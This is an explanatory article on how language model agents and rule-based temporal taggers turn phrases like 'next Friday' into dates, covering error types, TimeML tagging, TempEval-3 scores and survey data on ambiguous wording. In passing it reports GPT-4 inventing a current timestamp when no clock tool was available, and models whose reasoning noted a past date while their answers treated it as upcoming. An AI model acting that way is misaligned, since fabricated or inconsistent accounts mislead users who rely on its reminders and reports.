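# How reliably language model agents resolve relative time expressions before acting

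## What an agent must do to turn "next Friday" into a date

A relative time expression is a phrase, such as "tomorrow" or "two weeks later", that names a time only in relation to another time. Listeners usually work out the day without effort, but calendars, booking systems and reminder programs store dates and clock times, so a person or program must turn "next Friday" into a date before these systems can use it. Language model agents now do some of this conversion and sometimes make mistakes.

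### Agents, tools and timestamps

A language model is a program trained to continue text. A language model agent is a system in which such a model also runs other programs for a user, through tool calls. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, such as one that creates a calendar event. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names the tool and fills in its arguments. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes five steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the code, the application sends back the result, and the model replies to the user or makes another call. When an agent creates a calendar event, the model only writes the date as text, and the application's code uses that date as written.

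Reminder code has to compare a stored time with a clock, so it can't use "next Friday" as an argument. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment for agents, developed at Apple, whose reminder tool takes a Unix timestamp, which is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Google's *Events* reference page specifies that the end of a calendar event should be a combined date and time in RFC 3339 format, with a time zone offset unless the call names the time zone separately.

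RFC 3339 is a timestamp format closely related to ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates and times. In 2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00, the date comes before the T, and the hour, minute and second come after it. The final -08:00 is the offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the reference for the world's time zones. Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC in winter and seven during daylight saving time. A final Z in place of the offset means the time is in UTC. ISO 8601 can also represent a whole day (2026-12-11), a week of the year (2026-W50) or a duration, such as two days (P2D). The Unix timestamp for the same moment is 1797037200, which hardly any user would recognize as a Friday afternoon.

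### Kinds of time expression

Researchers had classified time expressions well before language model agents existed. An absolute expression, such as "March 15, 2001" or "21st July 1985", contains everything needed to find it on the calendar. *Recognizing and Interpreting Temporal Expressions in Open Domain Texts* (Ahn, Fissaha Adafre and de Rijke, 2005) calls these expressions fully qualified. An absolute expression can still name a date that doesn't exist. One of the examples of absolute expressions in *Temporal expression normalisation in natural language texts* (Filannino, 2012) is 31/04/2011, although April has only thirty days.

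*Information Extraction*, a chapter of Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, includes "next semester" and "two weeks from yesterday" among its examples of relative time expressions. To place either on a calendar, an agent needs an anchor, which is the date, time and time zone from which to count. Normalization converts the phrase into a standard machine-readable value. In Filannino's example, a news text dated 17 April 2012 reports what the Italian prime minister said "yesterday", which normalizes to 2012-04-16.

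Relative expressions differ in what they are anchored to. A deictic expression, such as "yesterday" or "three weeks ago", is anchored to the moment of speaking (or, for a news article, the date of publication). An anaphoric expression, such as "the following day" or "the next week", is anchored to a time that the text or conversation has already mentioned. A user who has been discussing a flight on 4 January and then asks for a hired car "the following day" wants the car on 5 January, whatever today's date is. The two kinds of expression can have very similar wording. Ahn and colleagues list "next month" as deictic and "the next week" as anaphoric, although the phrases differ only in the unit of time and the word "the".

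### One request, step by step

At 17:30 on Wednesday 9 December 2026, a user in Los Angeles tells an agent: "remind me next Friday at 5 pm".

The agent first has to find the time expression, here "next Friday at 5 pm". This can be hard because some words that name a time don't specify when to do something. The textbook's examples are the novel *1984* and the song "Sunday Bloody Sunday". A user might well want a reminder to play that song next Friday, and the agent would have to ignore the "Sunday" in the title. After finding the right phrase, the agent can still go wrong at five later steps.

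The agent needs an anchor, the time from which to count. Because "next Friday" is deictic, the anchor is the moment of the request, here Wednesday 9 December at 17:30 in Los Angeles. Counting from the wrong "now" is an *anchor error*, and the most likely cause is an accurate clock set to UTC. At 17:30 in Los Angeles it is already 01:30 on Thursday 10 December in UTC, so a server that keeps UTC will report Thursday. If the user had asked for a reminder "tomorrow at 5 pm", the correct output would be 2026-12-10T17:00:00-08:00, but an agent that counted from the server's date would produce 2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00, a day late. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) includes an experiment that puts a UTC timestamp before each user message. A model given such timestamps has to know the user's time zone and convert to it before it can resolve "tomorrow".

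This error is hard to find because it is intermittent. On this Wednesday, the agent still resolves "next Friday" correctly, because the first Friday after the 9th is also the first Friday after the 10th. If the user makes the same request 24 hours later, the UTC date is already Friday the 11th, and an agent that looks for the first Friday after "today" chooses the 18th. Depending on the phrase and the weekday, the resulting date may be correct, a day off or a week off. During winter in Los Angeles, the local and UTC dates differ only from 16:00 to midnight, so a developer who tests in the mornings will never see the error.

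An agent may also have no access to the current time. Lu and colleagues removed the tool for reading it from some tasks, so that the correct response was to say the task could not be completed. In one of these tasks, GPT-4 made up a current timestamp and calculated from it.

With the anchor fixed, the agent has to choose a reading. "Next Friday" can be 11 December, two days away, or 18 December, nine days away; the textbook allows both, and English speakers disagree. An *interpretation error* is choosing a reading that the speaker did not intend. The agent makes this error if it outputs 2026-12-18T17:00:00-08:00 when the user means the 11th, or 2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00 when the user means the 18th. Unlike the other errors, this one would get past a checker with a perfect clock and flawless arithmetic, because the words themselves allow either date. From here on, we assume that the user means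 the 11th.

Then comes the computation. Number the days of the week from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7. The number of days to add is the target weekday minus the anchor's weekday, modulo 7 (that is, the remainder after taking out whole weeks), or 7 if the result is zero. For a Friday counted from a Wednesday this gives

(5 − 3) mod 7 = 2,

and 9 + 2 = 11. The other reading adds a further 7. An *arithmetic error* is having the right anchor and the right reading and still computing the wrong date or time, for instance 2026-12-12T17:00:00-08:00, which is a Saturday.

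The calculation is easy once the agent knows that 9 December is a Wednesday, but a bare date or a Unix timestamp does not show the weekday. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) puts finding the weekday of an arbitrary date in the hardest of its three levels of date problem, above crossing the end of a month or allowing for a leap year. It gives agents date tools because unaided calculation becomes unreliable in such cases. Lu and colleagues report a clear example from GPT-4. Asked for "next Friday 5PM", the model added 6 days and 16 hours to the current timestamp without looking up the current weekday. That shift reaches a Friday at 5 pm only if the request comes at 1 am on a Saturday. Applied to the Los Angeles request, it gives 09:30 on Wednesday 16 December. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this example illustrates the arithmetic error but is weak evidence of how often such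 errors happen.

Ahn and colleagues divide normalization into five stages: look up the individual words, combine them into a meaning that does not yet depend on context, use the context to classify the expression (as looking forward or back, and as a point in time or a duration), keep track of the reference time, and compute the value. Early normalizers stopped at roughly this point, with a value attached to a phrase in a document. An agent must also pass the value to a tool and then behave accordingly, and both steps introduce further errors.

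To hand the time over, the agent writes it in the format the tool expects, here 2026-12-11T17:00:00-08:00. An *encoding error* occurs when the agent has the right time but writes it wrongly in the tool's argument. For example, a model that correctly settles on Friday the 11th at 5 pm but writes 2026-12-11T17:00:00Z requests 5 pm UTC, which is 9 am in Los Angeles. Writing the offset as -07:00 is a subtler error. The sample call in Google's *Create events* guide uses that offset with a Los Angeles time zone, which is correct because the sample event is in May. An agent that copied that offset for the December reminder would set it for 4 pm.

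Last, the agent has to act on the time it worked out and stay consistent with it. An *application error* occurs when the agent works out the time correctly but then acts or advises as if it were different. Suppose the user comes back on Saturday 12 December and asks what is still to do. The agent notes that Friday the 11th has passed, but then replies that the reminder is coming up on Friday.

An agent can correctly reason that a date has passed and still act as if it hasn't. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a record of an appointment, moved a simulated clock 30 or 120 days past it, and had the user ask how to plan the evening. Four of the models had readable reasoning. In 116 of their 346 cases, the reasoning stated that the date had passed, but the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming, down to telling the user what to prepare. The conversations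 were synthetic and in Chinese. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, account for 111 of the 116 failures, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of the first, had none in 84 cases. The problem therefore looks more specific to particular models than inherent in agents.

### Why a wrong date in a tool call is worse than one in an answer

If a user asks a chatbot what date next Friday is and gets "18 December", they can object if they meant the 11th. In a tool call, the date is in an argument that the user may never see. The application runs the call, the tool reports success, and the model writes something like "Done, I'll remind you next Friday", which repeats the user's ambiguous words without showing which Friday the agent chose.

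The software between the model and the tool checks only the form of a call, so it can't catch a well-formed call with the wrong date. OpenAI's guide recommends a strict mode that makes calls conform to the tool's declared list of arguments and their types. This can stop a call with a missing argument, but not a call for the wrong Friday. In an example from *PORTool* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, a small model was asked what date falls 70 days after March 21 and sent a date tool the value 2023-03-21. The tool rejected it because it also required a time of day. The model added midnight, and the tool returned Tuesday 30 May 2023, although the user had never mentioned a year. The assumed year does little harm in this answer, since 70 days after March 21 is May 30 in every year, but a reminder set for that date would already have been in the past when the user asked.

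In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a valid format was poor evidence of a correct time. On its 500 realistically worded problems about civil time, meaning clock and calendar time as set by law, GPT-5-nano gave a validly formatted answer 95.6% of the time and the correct answer 73.2% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 96.8% and 57.8%. Nobody should expect error rates this high for ordinary reminders, because these are small models, well behind the best of late 2026, and the problems lean heavily on awkward cases such as clock changes and the international date line.

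An agent could resolve much of the uncertainty by reading the date back to the user ("Friday 11 December at 5 pm, is that right?"). Lu and colleagues observe that most designs let the model decide when a request needs confirmation, and their own test environment does not cover that decision.

If the agent sets a reminder without confirming the date, the user may not discover a mistake in time to fix it. A reminder that arrives a week early is a nuisance, but it reveals the error before the appointment. If the reminder is set a week late, a user relying on it learns of the mistake only after missing the appointment.

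## Temporal annotation standards and rule-based taggers

Computational linguists were writing temporal taggers, programs that find the time expressions in a text and convert them to dates, long before language model agents existed. To train a tagger or measure its accuracy, researchers need texts in which people have marked every time expression and recorded its value, and these annotators need a common notation.

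Most of the field adopted TimeML, a markup language for events and times that a group around James Pustejovsky of Brandeis University began in 2002. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later made it a standard, ISO-TimeML. ISO's *Language resource management* (2012) sets out that standard with examples from TimeBank, a collection of 183 annotated English news texts.

### The TIMEX3 tag

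In TimeML, annotators enclose each time expression in a TIMEX3 tag. The language's specification, *TimeML* (Ingria and Pustejovsky), allows four types of expression, and *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1* (Saurí, Littman and colleagues, 2004) explains them with examples. A DATE is a calendar time ("yesterday", "the summer of 1964"), and a TIME is a time of day, even a vague one ("last night"). A DURATION is a length of time ("48 hours"), and a SET is a recurring time ("twice a week").

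The tag's value attribute holds the normalized time in a format that extends ISO 8601, for example by adding the code TEV for an evening. An X stands for a digit that the text doesn't specify, so "the second of December" becomes XXXX-12-02 when the text gives no year.

A relative expression can also have an anchorTimeID attribute, which holds the identifier of its anchor's tag. In a news article, the anchor is often the publication date. Here are the tags for three phrases that the user in Los Angeles might type on Wednesday 9 December 2026, with t0 as the anchor.

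```
<TIMEX3 tid="t0" type="DATE" value="2026-12-09"
        functionInDocument="CREATION_TIME"/>

<TIMEX3 tid="t1" type="DATE" value="2026-12-10"
        temporalFunction="true" anchorTimeID="t0">tomorrow</TIMEX3>

<TIMEX3 tid="t2" type="DATE" value="2026-12-11"
        temporalFunction="true" anchorTimeID="t0">next Friday</TIMEX3>

<TIMEX3 tid="t3" type="SET" value="XXXX-WXX-1"
        quant="EVERY">every Monday</TIMEX3>
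```

The t0 tag encloses no words because the user did not type the date; TimeML allows empty tags for times that a text leaves implicit. temporalFunction="true" marks a value that must be computed from another time. In the last tag, XXXX-WXX-1 means day 1 (Monday) of any week in any year. That tag needs no anchor because "every Monday" describes the same pattern whenever the user says it, but an agent would still need the current date to work out that the first reminder falls on 14 December.

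TimeML handles anaphoric time expressions by anchoring them to other time expressions, which can have anchors of their own. In "Mary left on Thursday and John arrived the day after", Saurí and colleagues anchor "the day" to "Thursday" and "Thursday" to a time outside the sentence. For the hired car, an annotator would likewise anchor "the following day" to the flight on 4 January.

The reminder request "next Friday at 5 pm" needs two time tags. Saurí and colleagues tag "Friday evening" as one time expression but split "Friday at 8:00 p.m." into two, because the word "at" has its own tag. A developer using a TimeML tagger for reminders would therefore have to combine the date and time, then add the UTC offset before the calendar could use the result.

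People also make mistakes with weekdays. To explain the value of "Friday evening", the guidelines assume a document created on "Tuesday, January 8th, 2001", which was a Monday, though the value they give, the evening of 12 January, is correct. They also treat "two weeks from next Tuesday" as two expressions in one place and as one in another. TIMEX3 has no adequate notation for some phrases, a gap that a later scheme called SCATE tries to fill.

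### How TempEval-3 scored taggers

TempEval, a series of shared tasks in which competing teams built systems for the same data, began in 2007 with a task on putting events and times in order. TempEval-2 followed in 2010, and UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues organized TempEval-3 in 2013 (*SemEval-2013 Task 1*). In one part of TempEval-3, systems had to find each time expression in a set of news articles and give its type and value. The 2015 follow-up, QA TempEval, used the systems' output to answer questions about the documents instead of comparing their tags with a human key (SemEval, 2015).

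Researchers still use the TempEval-3 test set, which has 138 time expressions in 20 articles. Strict matching requires a system to tag exactly the same words as the human annotators, while relaxed matching requires only one word in common. Under relaxed matching, a system that tags only "Friday" in "next Friday" still gets credit for finding the expression.

Leaving words out of a tagged expression can change its value, however. *A Modular Approach for Multilingual Timex Detection and Normalization* (Escribano, Rigau and Agerri, 2023) gives a Spanish example. A system that tags "15 días" (15 days) instead of "dentro de 15 días" (in 15 days) outputs the duration P15D, but the text refers to the date 17 June 1999.

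Suppose the human annotators marked G expressions, the system tagged T, and M of the system's tags match. Precision is M/T, recall is M/G, and F1, which combines them, is 2M/(T + G). The main score for normalization, value F1, replaces the matches with the number C of matches that also have the correct value:

value F1 = 2C / (T + G).

*ManTIME* (Filannino, Brown and Nenadic, 2013) reports its entry's results as percentages, from which we can recover the counts. The best run tagged 123 expressions, and the human annotators tagged 138. Of the run's 123 tags, 117 overlapped a human tag, 97 matched one exactly, and 90 had the correct value. Relaxed F1 was therefore 234/261, or 89.7%, strict F1 was 194/261, or 74.3%, and value F1 was 180/261, or 69.0%.

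A system can raise its value F1 by leaving expressions untagged. If ManTIME had left untagged 20 of the 27 expressions it found but gave the wrong value, T would have dropped to 103 and value F1 would have risen to 180/241, or 74.7%, without any more correct dates. Escribano and colleagues found that this effect favoured HeidelTime, whose rules are designed to detect only what they can normalize. For instance, it doesn't tag "the day", because the phrase can mean almost any day. For software that acts, some reward for leaving an expression untagged is reasonable, provided that the software then asks the user about it. A reminder program that missed "Friday" and didn't ask would be no better than one that got the date wrong.

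### Finding the expression and choosing a Friday

*SUTime* (Chang and Manning, 2012) describes an English tagger that uses only fixed rules, so the same text and reference date always produce the same output. *BERT got a Date* (Almasian, Aumiller and Gertz, 2021) summarizes its three levels of rules. The first level uses text patterns to pick out relevant words and short groups of words, such as "two weeks" and "next Friday" in "two weeks from next Friday". The second combines these into a larger expression, here a date two weeks after another date. The third filters out unwanted candidates, such as the "may" in "you may go". The tagger can then resolve the expression using a reference date. From 9 December 2026, next Friday is the 11th and two weeks later is 25 December.

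HeidelTime, built by Strötgen and Gertz (2010) at the University of Heidelberg, also finds expressions mainly by matching text patterns. It normalizes them using stored knowledge (for example, that "Friday" is the fifth day of the week) and clues from the surrounding language. The patterns, lookup tables and rules are in files separate from the program, so a linguist can add a language without changing the code.

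In a conference poster, Strötgen and Gertz count the choice of reference time among the main difficulties. The right choice depends heavily on the type of text. In news, the publication date is usually a good anchor for "yesterday" or "Friday". In a history of a war, the publication date is useless because "the following day" and even "on Friday" count from whatever date the narrative has reached. HeidelTime therefore has a setting for the type of text, and the person running it also supplies the publication date. Escribano and colleagues, for example, set the text type to "NEWS" and supplied each document's creation date.

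Even with the right anchor date, a bare "Friday" can mean the Friday before or after it. In an article published on Wednesday 9 December 2026, "the board met Friday" refers to 4 December and "the board will meet Friday" to 11 December. *Automatic Rule Generation for Time Expression Normalization* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, in which the system calculates a date and then checks it against the tense of the verb. Counting forward from Wednesday gives 11 December, two days after publication, which fits "will meet". If the verb is "met", the system has to go back a week to 4 December.

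UWTime, a 2014 system for English, uses a grammar to generate the possible meanings of a phrase and a trained classifier to select among them using features of the context. ARTime, introduced by Ding and colleagues, learns the rules themselves. For each phrase in its training data, it searches for steps that lead from the document's creation date to the value a human annotator wrote down. If an article from May 2021 contains "last month" with the annotated value 2021-04, both "go back one month" and "set the month to April" produce that value. ARTime keeps the rule that recurs most often across the training data, which eliminates coincidental matches such as "set the month to April".

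Some rules are still disputable. Ding and colleagues' rule for "last October" goes back one year and then sets the month to October. This is correct in May, but in December 2026 the rule would return October 2025, when the user may well mean October 2026.

### Scores on news and on tweets

Ding and colleagues ran the main systems on TempEval-3 and on a set of 200 tweets containing 237 time expressions. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of all human-marked expressions for which the system produced the correct value. Value F1 measures finding and normalizing expressions together, as in the ManTIME example.

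| System | News: accuracy | News: value F1 | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: value F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeidelTime | 76.1 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| SUTime | 70.3 | 69.0 | 88.6 | 87.0 |
| UWTime | 82.6 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| ARTime | 75.4 | 74.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

(ARTime does not find expressions itself; its F1 scores here use a separate program, PTime, for that step. UWTime's developers published a slightly lower value F1 for the news articles, 82.4.)

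On news, the two best systems are close: HeidelTime's F1 corresponds to 105 correct values out of 138, and UWTime's to 110. With so few expressions, sampling error alone could shift either system's accuracy by about seven points either way, so these scores are weak evidence that UWTime is better. Both systems beat SUTime, which has 97 correct values, but the evidence is somewhat stronger for UWTime than for HeidelTime.

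On tweets, SUTime beat HeidelTime by eight points of F1. HeidelTime tagged 192 expressions and gave the correct value for 169, a precision of 88.0%. SUTime tagged 246 and got 210 right, a precision of 85.4%. HeidelTime was slightly more dependable when it produced a date, but it missed many more expressions. A developer choosing between them for short informal messages would have to decide whether a missed phrase or a wrong date does more harm, which F1 doesn't measure.

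The annotation also affects the scores. In the original annotation of the tweets, a bare "2014" often had the value 2014-XX-XX, meaning "a day in 2014", so the rule-based systems lost points for answering 2014. Ding and colleagues corrected the annotation, and the table uses their version. HeidelTime's accuracy on the original was 66.2%, about five points lower, even though it produced the same dates.

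### What the taggers got wrong

Most of HeidelTime's errors on the English news articles were in identifying time expressions rather than calculating their values. In Escribano and colleagues' run, the system failed on 35 of the 138 expressions. It missed 17, tagged the wrong words in 5, and gave the wrong value for the other 13. Three of those 13 values were correct but written differently from the human annotation, such as P1DE (one decade) instead of P10Y (ten years).

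Escribano and colleagues also tested TimeNorm, a grammar-based normalizer, on the same articles. They gave it the correct text of each time expression, so all 29 of its errors are in the value it assigned. It had no suitable rule for nine expressions, and for five it chose the wrong one of several possible dates, such as placing "April 7" in 2012 instead of 2013. Other errors came from vague phrases whose values the annotators had left partly open, or from confusing a duration with a point on the calendar, since "a year" can mean a length of twelve months or one particular year.

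Ding and colleagues counted the ARTime errors that information about tense would have prevented. On news, these made up 6 of 34 errors, or about 18%. In an article from May 2021, for instance, "finished in June" has to mean June 2020. Perfect information about tense would have raised ARTime's accuracy on news from 75.4% to 79.7%. The largest category of errors, 41% on news and half on tweets, involved phrases whose pattern had not appeared in the training data. Two of the 138 news expressions were about the "flu season", which the annotators had normalized as winter.

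Each of these lists contains few simple errors in date arithmetic, because ordinary code does the addition once a rule has reduced "next Friday" to a number of days. The remaining work is mostly finding the phrase and deciding what the writer meant.

### From news articles to commands

The vocabulary of time is fairly small. When Ding and colleagues added HeidelTime's expert rules to ARTime, the combined system needed only about 40 rules for each test set. Phrases such as "tomorrow" and "in two weeks" are among the easiest for a tagger, and people use phrases like these in commands. There is little reason to think that recognizing them is the hard part when an agent sets a reminder.

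These systems' scores do not transfer well to agents. A news article has one publication date, and everyone who ran these systems supplied it. An agent has to get the date from a clock that may be set to UTC, and in a conversation that runs over several days, "now" changes with each message. TempEval-3 could not reveal such anchor errors because no system had to find the date. It also scored only the type and value attributes, not anchorTimeID, so a tagger would have lost the same point for counting correctly from the wrong date as for counting wrongly from the right one.

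News mostly reports past events, and the rules reflect that. When a phrase could refer to an earlier or a later date, TimeNorm chooses the earlier one. Escribano and colleagues' Spanish grammar, for example, interprets "6 de marzo" as the most recent 6 March before the anchor. If the user in Los Angeles asked on 9 December 2026 for a table "on March 6", a normalizer with this rule would return 6 March 2026, nine months in the past, when the user means 2027.

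Reversing the rule for commands would be easy and usually right, but it would fail on "email Ana the notes from Friday", where Friday is in the past. Checking the tense doesn't help much, because imperative verbs such as "email" and "remind" are neither past nor future. The clue in this request is the word "notes", since notes normally exist only after a meeting. In other requests, the answer is in an earlier part of the conversation, which a tagger built to read one document at a time would not use.

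The TempEval-3 test set also has a different mix of expressions from the requests an agent receives. Almasian and colleagues count 138 expressions in it, of which 96 are dates, 34 are durations, 4 are times of day and 4 are recurring times. A reminder usually needs a time of day, and many calendar events recur, so the test set has only eight examples of two types that an agent most often has to get right. HeidelTime's 76% accuracy on news is not an estimate of how often it would set a reminder correctly. The true figure could be much higher for simple requests, or lower if the tagger had to process a long conversation.

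### What replaced the rules

Neural networks replaced rule-based taggers for finding time expressions before they replaced them for working out values. Almasian and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to mark time expressions and their types. Their best model reached a relaxed F1 of 98.5% on TempEval-3, against 90.7% for HeidelTime, but it did not compute dates. Its training also depended a good deal on HeidelTime. Before the final training on human annotations, the researchers trained the model on a million paragraphs of news that HeidelTime had tagged automatically.

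In 2023, Escribano and colleagues still paired a neural detector of time expressions with a hand-written grammar that assigned their values. On the English test articles, the better of their two versions reached a value F1 of 79.7%, slightly above the 78.1% of HeidelTime, which was first published thirteen years earlier. On the Spanish articles, it trailed HeidelTime by more than six points.

Agents have since changed how software handles these phrases more than any new tagger has. A general language model now often finds the expression, chooses a reading, does the calculation and writes the tool's argument without using TIMEX3 tags. It is hard to tell from this line of research whether the model does this more accurately than the rules did. In *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application*, Su, Howard and Bethard (2025) reviewed the field and found that researchers had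 barely explored how well models such as GPT-4 normalize time expressions. Of the 32 datasets they examined, 20 were mainly news. They list one, PATE, that Zarcone and colleagues made in 2020 for virtual assistants, where the text to normalize is a user's request.

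## Expressions with more than one correct reading

An agent that knows the current date and calculates correctly can still set a reminder for the wrong Friday, because English speakers follow different rules for "next Friday". Michigan Public (2017) notes that usage guides call "next" ambiguous, but some phrases that contain it are clear. In February, "next month" means March, but "next June" could mean the June four months away or the one sixteen months away.

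### "Next", "this" and "last"

Some speakers use "next Friday" for the nearest Friday ahead, not counting today. Others mean the Friday of the following calendar week, and for them the date can depend on when the week begins. Druide's language column *There's Always Next Week* points out that ISO 8601 starts the week on Monday, while many calendars start it on Sunday. The teaching website English Lessons Brighton counts days instead of weeks, so "this Friday" falls within the next six days and "next Friday" is seven to thirteen days away.

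Here are the December 2026 dates that each rule gives for "next Friday", depending on the day on which the user says it.

| Said on | Nearest Friday ahead | Friday of next week, Monday start | Friday of next week, Sunday start | Friday 7 to 13 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Tuesday 8 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wednesday 9 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Thursday 10 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
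| Friday 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Saturday 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| Sunday 13 | 18 | 18 | 25 | 25 |

All four columns agree only when the user speaks on a Friday.

"Next Friday" could mean the nearest Friday, since "next" elsewhere means the one immediately after, as in "the next day". But a speaker who meant that day could have used a simpler phrase. On Thursday the 10th, someone who meant the 11th would say "tomorrow", so "next Friday" almost certainly means the 18th. Druide makes this argument for "today" and "tomorrow", where it is strong. The argument is weaker on a Wednesday, because although the speaker could have said "Friday" or "this Friday", plenty of people say "next Friday" for a day two days away.

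Software can misread a relative date that no human reader would get wrong. *When is Next Tuesday?* (Miles), a blog post, describes how Outlook, Microsoft's email program, offers to create appointments from phrases it finds in messages. When an email that arrived on a Monday mentioned "next Tuesday", Outlook proposed an appointment for the following day. A programmer could prevent this mistake with one extra condition.

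"This Friday" causes less trouble, because from Monday to Thursday every rule gives the 11th. On Saturday the 12th, though, the Friday of the current week was yesterday, and the coming Friday is the 18th. A request to book something must mean the 18th, but a question such as "what was on my calendar this Friday?" must mean the 11th.

"Last Friday" can mean the most recent Friday or the Friday of the previous calendar week. On Wednesday 9 December, both readings give 4 December, but "last Monday" could be 7 December or 30 November. In the middle of a week, "last" is therefore ambiguous for days early in the week, and "next" for days late in the week. A developer who tested only "last Friday" and "next Monday" on a Wednesday could easily miss the ambiguity.

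### What people say they mean

In September 2021, YouGov asked Britons on a Monday and Tuesday what they would call the coming weekend (*Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'*). Overall, 56% chose "next weekend" and 40% chose "this weekend". Among people aged 18 to 29, however, 59% chose "this weekend" and 30% "next weekend", while about 70% of those aged 50 and over chose "next weekend".

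YouGov also asked about the weekend after the coming one, which 23% of all respondents and 49% of the youngest group called "next weekend". If a British user says "next weekend" to an agent on a Monday, the coming weekend is the better guess across the whole population (56% to 23%), but the later weekend is the better guess for a user under 30 (49% to 30%). Any single default would be wrong for many people. These odds are rough because the survey asked people what they would call a given weekend, whereas an agent has to work out which weekend the user means. The survey was also about weekends, and the split for "next Friday" could be different.

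The meaning may also vary by region. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what next week means* gives the example of "next Sunday" in a week when the coming Sunday is 10 April. The phrase usually means the 10th in southern England, but is more likely to mean the 17th in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States. YouGov, by contrast, presents its weekend results as a matter of age, not region.

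How ambiguous a phrase is also depends on the number of days between the time of speaking and the date. In a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *See you next Tuesday*, Wohlin (2019) varied this gap in an experiment using "next" and "last" with named days and months. Participants found the phrases most ambiguous when the gap was medium-length. This fits the argument about "tomorrow", which removes the doubt when the date is very close.

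Requests to move an appointment can also be ambiguous. "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward by two days" is a standard test sentence in research on how people think about time. English speakers split almost evenly on whether the meeting is now on Friday or Monday. *Moving beyond 'Next Wednesday'* (Feist and Duffy, 2015) examines what affects their interpretation. An agent asked to move a meeting "forward two days" could identify the original Wednesday correctly and still put the meeting four days from where the user wants it.

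### A weekday on its own

A weekday name without "next" is also ambiguous, because "Monday" can mean a day in the past or the future. In *What's the Date?*, Mazur and Dale (2008) compared ten ways of choosing the intended day, counting from the date of each document. They used 367 bare weekday names from a standard collection of English texts, about 80% of them from newswire stories.

The simplest methods ignore the rest of the sentence. Always choosing the most recent matching day, counting the document's own date, was right 86.1% of the time. Always choosing the earliest matching day from the document's date onwards was right 64.9% of the time. Both did fairly well because 189 of the weekday names referred to the document's own date, 127 to an earlier day and 51 to a later one. News agencies routinely write "on Tuesday" in a story published that Tuesday, but people rarely ask for a same-day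 reminder that way, since "today" is shorter.

Baldwin's earlier method resolves a weekday name to the matching day in the seven-day window centred on the document's date. It scored 94.3% without any grammatical analysis. Methods that relied on verb tense scored slightly lower, between 89.7% and 92.6%. Mazur and Dale combined the two approaches and got the best score, 95.9%. If "since" comes just before the weekday, their method chooses a past date. Otherwise it uses the tense of any verb within three words of the weekday, or Baldwin's window if there is none. They developed it by studying the errors of Baldwin's method, apparently on the same examples used to score it, so it would probably do a little worse on new text.

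The rule that works well on news would work badly for bookings. If a user says "book a table for Monday" on Wednesday 9 December, the seven-day window runs from Sunday the 6th to Saturday the 12th, so the rule picks Monday the 7th, which has already passed. The combined method makes the same mistake because "book" is four words away from "Monday", too far for its verb search to find.

Simple rules fail on some of the sentences. Mazur and Dale cite a report that a summit "had been planned for Wednesday but was postponed", which a journalist could write before or after that Wednesday. They also contrast showing someone pictures "on Monday" with showing them pictures "from Monday". The second phrase could mean pictures taken on a past Monday, or showings that begin on a future one.

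### The default depends on the task

It is reasonable to assume by default that an ambiguous time expression refers to the future when scheduling, and to the past when searching a user's history. Mazur and Dale mention an earlier system for scheduling emails that assumed every weekday name referred to the future, which its developers chose after an informal check of email data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemFuse*, give a recent example with the rule written out in plain English. MemFuse is a memory system for agents, developed at Xiaomi and Nanjing University, that stores observations from phones, watches, cameras and other sources. Before each search, a language model turns the question into a search plan, which can include a time window. The instructions to that model contain these rules for dates:

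- A weekday without a calendar date means the most recent such day at or before the time of the question.
- If the question comes on that same weekday and the event could already have happened, the date is today.
- "Last", "yesterday", "tonight" and similar words count strictly from the time of the question.
- If the model can't work out the date confidently, it should report a confidence below 0.6 instead of inventing a date.

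On Wednesday 9 December, "What did I order on Monday?" would lead to a search of 7 December, whereas "book a table for Monday" should lead to a booking for the 14th. Both readings of "Monday" are equally valid, so an agent that can both search memory and make bookings needs to support both and choose between them for each request.

The correct reading depends on whether the event is past or future, and the choice of tool is only a clue to that. MemFuse also stores plans that users have mentioned, so a question like "What did I say I'd do on Monday?" may well be about a Monday that hasn't come yet. The rule would still send the search to the 7th.

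MemFuse's test results are weak evidence for the weekday rule. The instructions for checking its test data give the dates of a single week, Monday 11 May to Sunday 17 May 2026. Within one week, each weekday name fits only one date, so a search is unlikely to return the wrong Monday.

### When the conversation has already chosen a week

Counting from today by default can also fail when the conversation has moved on to another week. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and New Mexico State University recorded Spanish conversations in which two people arranged a meeting. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* describes a system that Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues built to work out the times the speakers meant.

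The system keeps a list of every time mentioned, with the most recent first. It tries several rules on each new phrase, some deictic (counting from the day of the conversation) and some anaphoric (building on a time in the list). Each rule has a starting score that reflects how much the researchers trusted it. The main rules follow, with the researchers' examples.

| New phrase | Time it builds on | Result | Starting score |
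|---|---|---|---|
| "tomorrow" | the day of the conversation | the day after | 0.9 |
| "Wednesday at 2" | the day of the conversation, Monday 19 August | 2 pm, Wednesday 21 August | 0.4 |
| "How about 2?" | Tuesday 30 January, mentioned earlier | 2 pm, Tuesday 30 January | 0.8 |
| "Friday at 2" | Wednesday 2 August, mentioned earlier | 2 pm, Friday 4 August | 0.6 |
| "Monday sounds good" | 2 pm, Monday 19 August, mentioned earlier | Monday 19 August | 0.5 |
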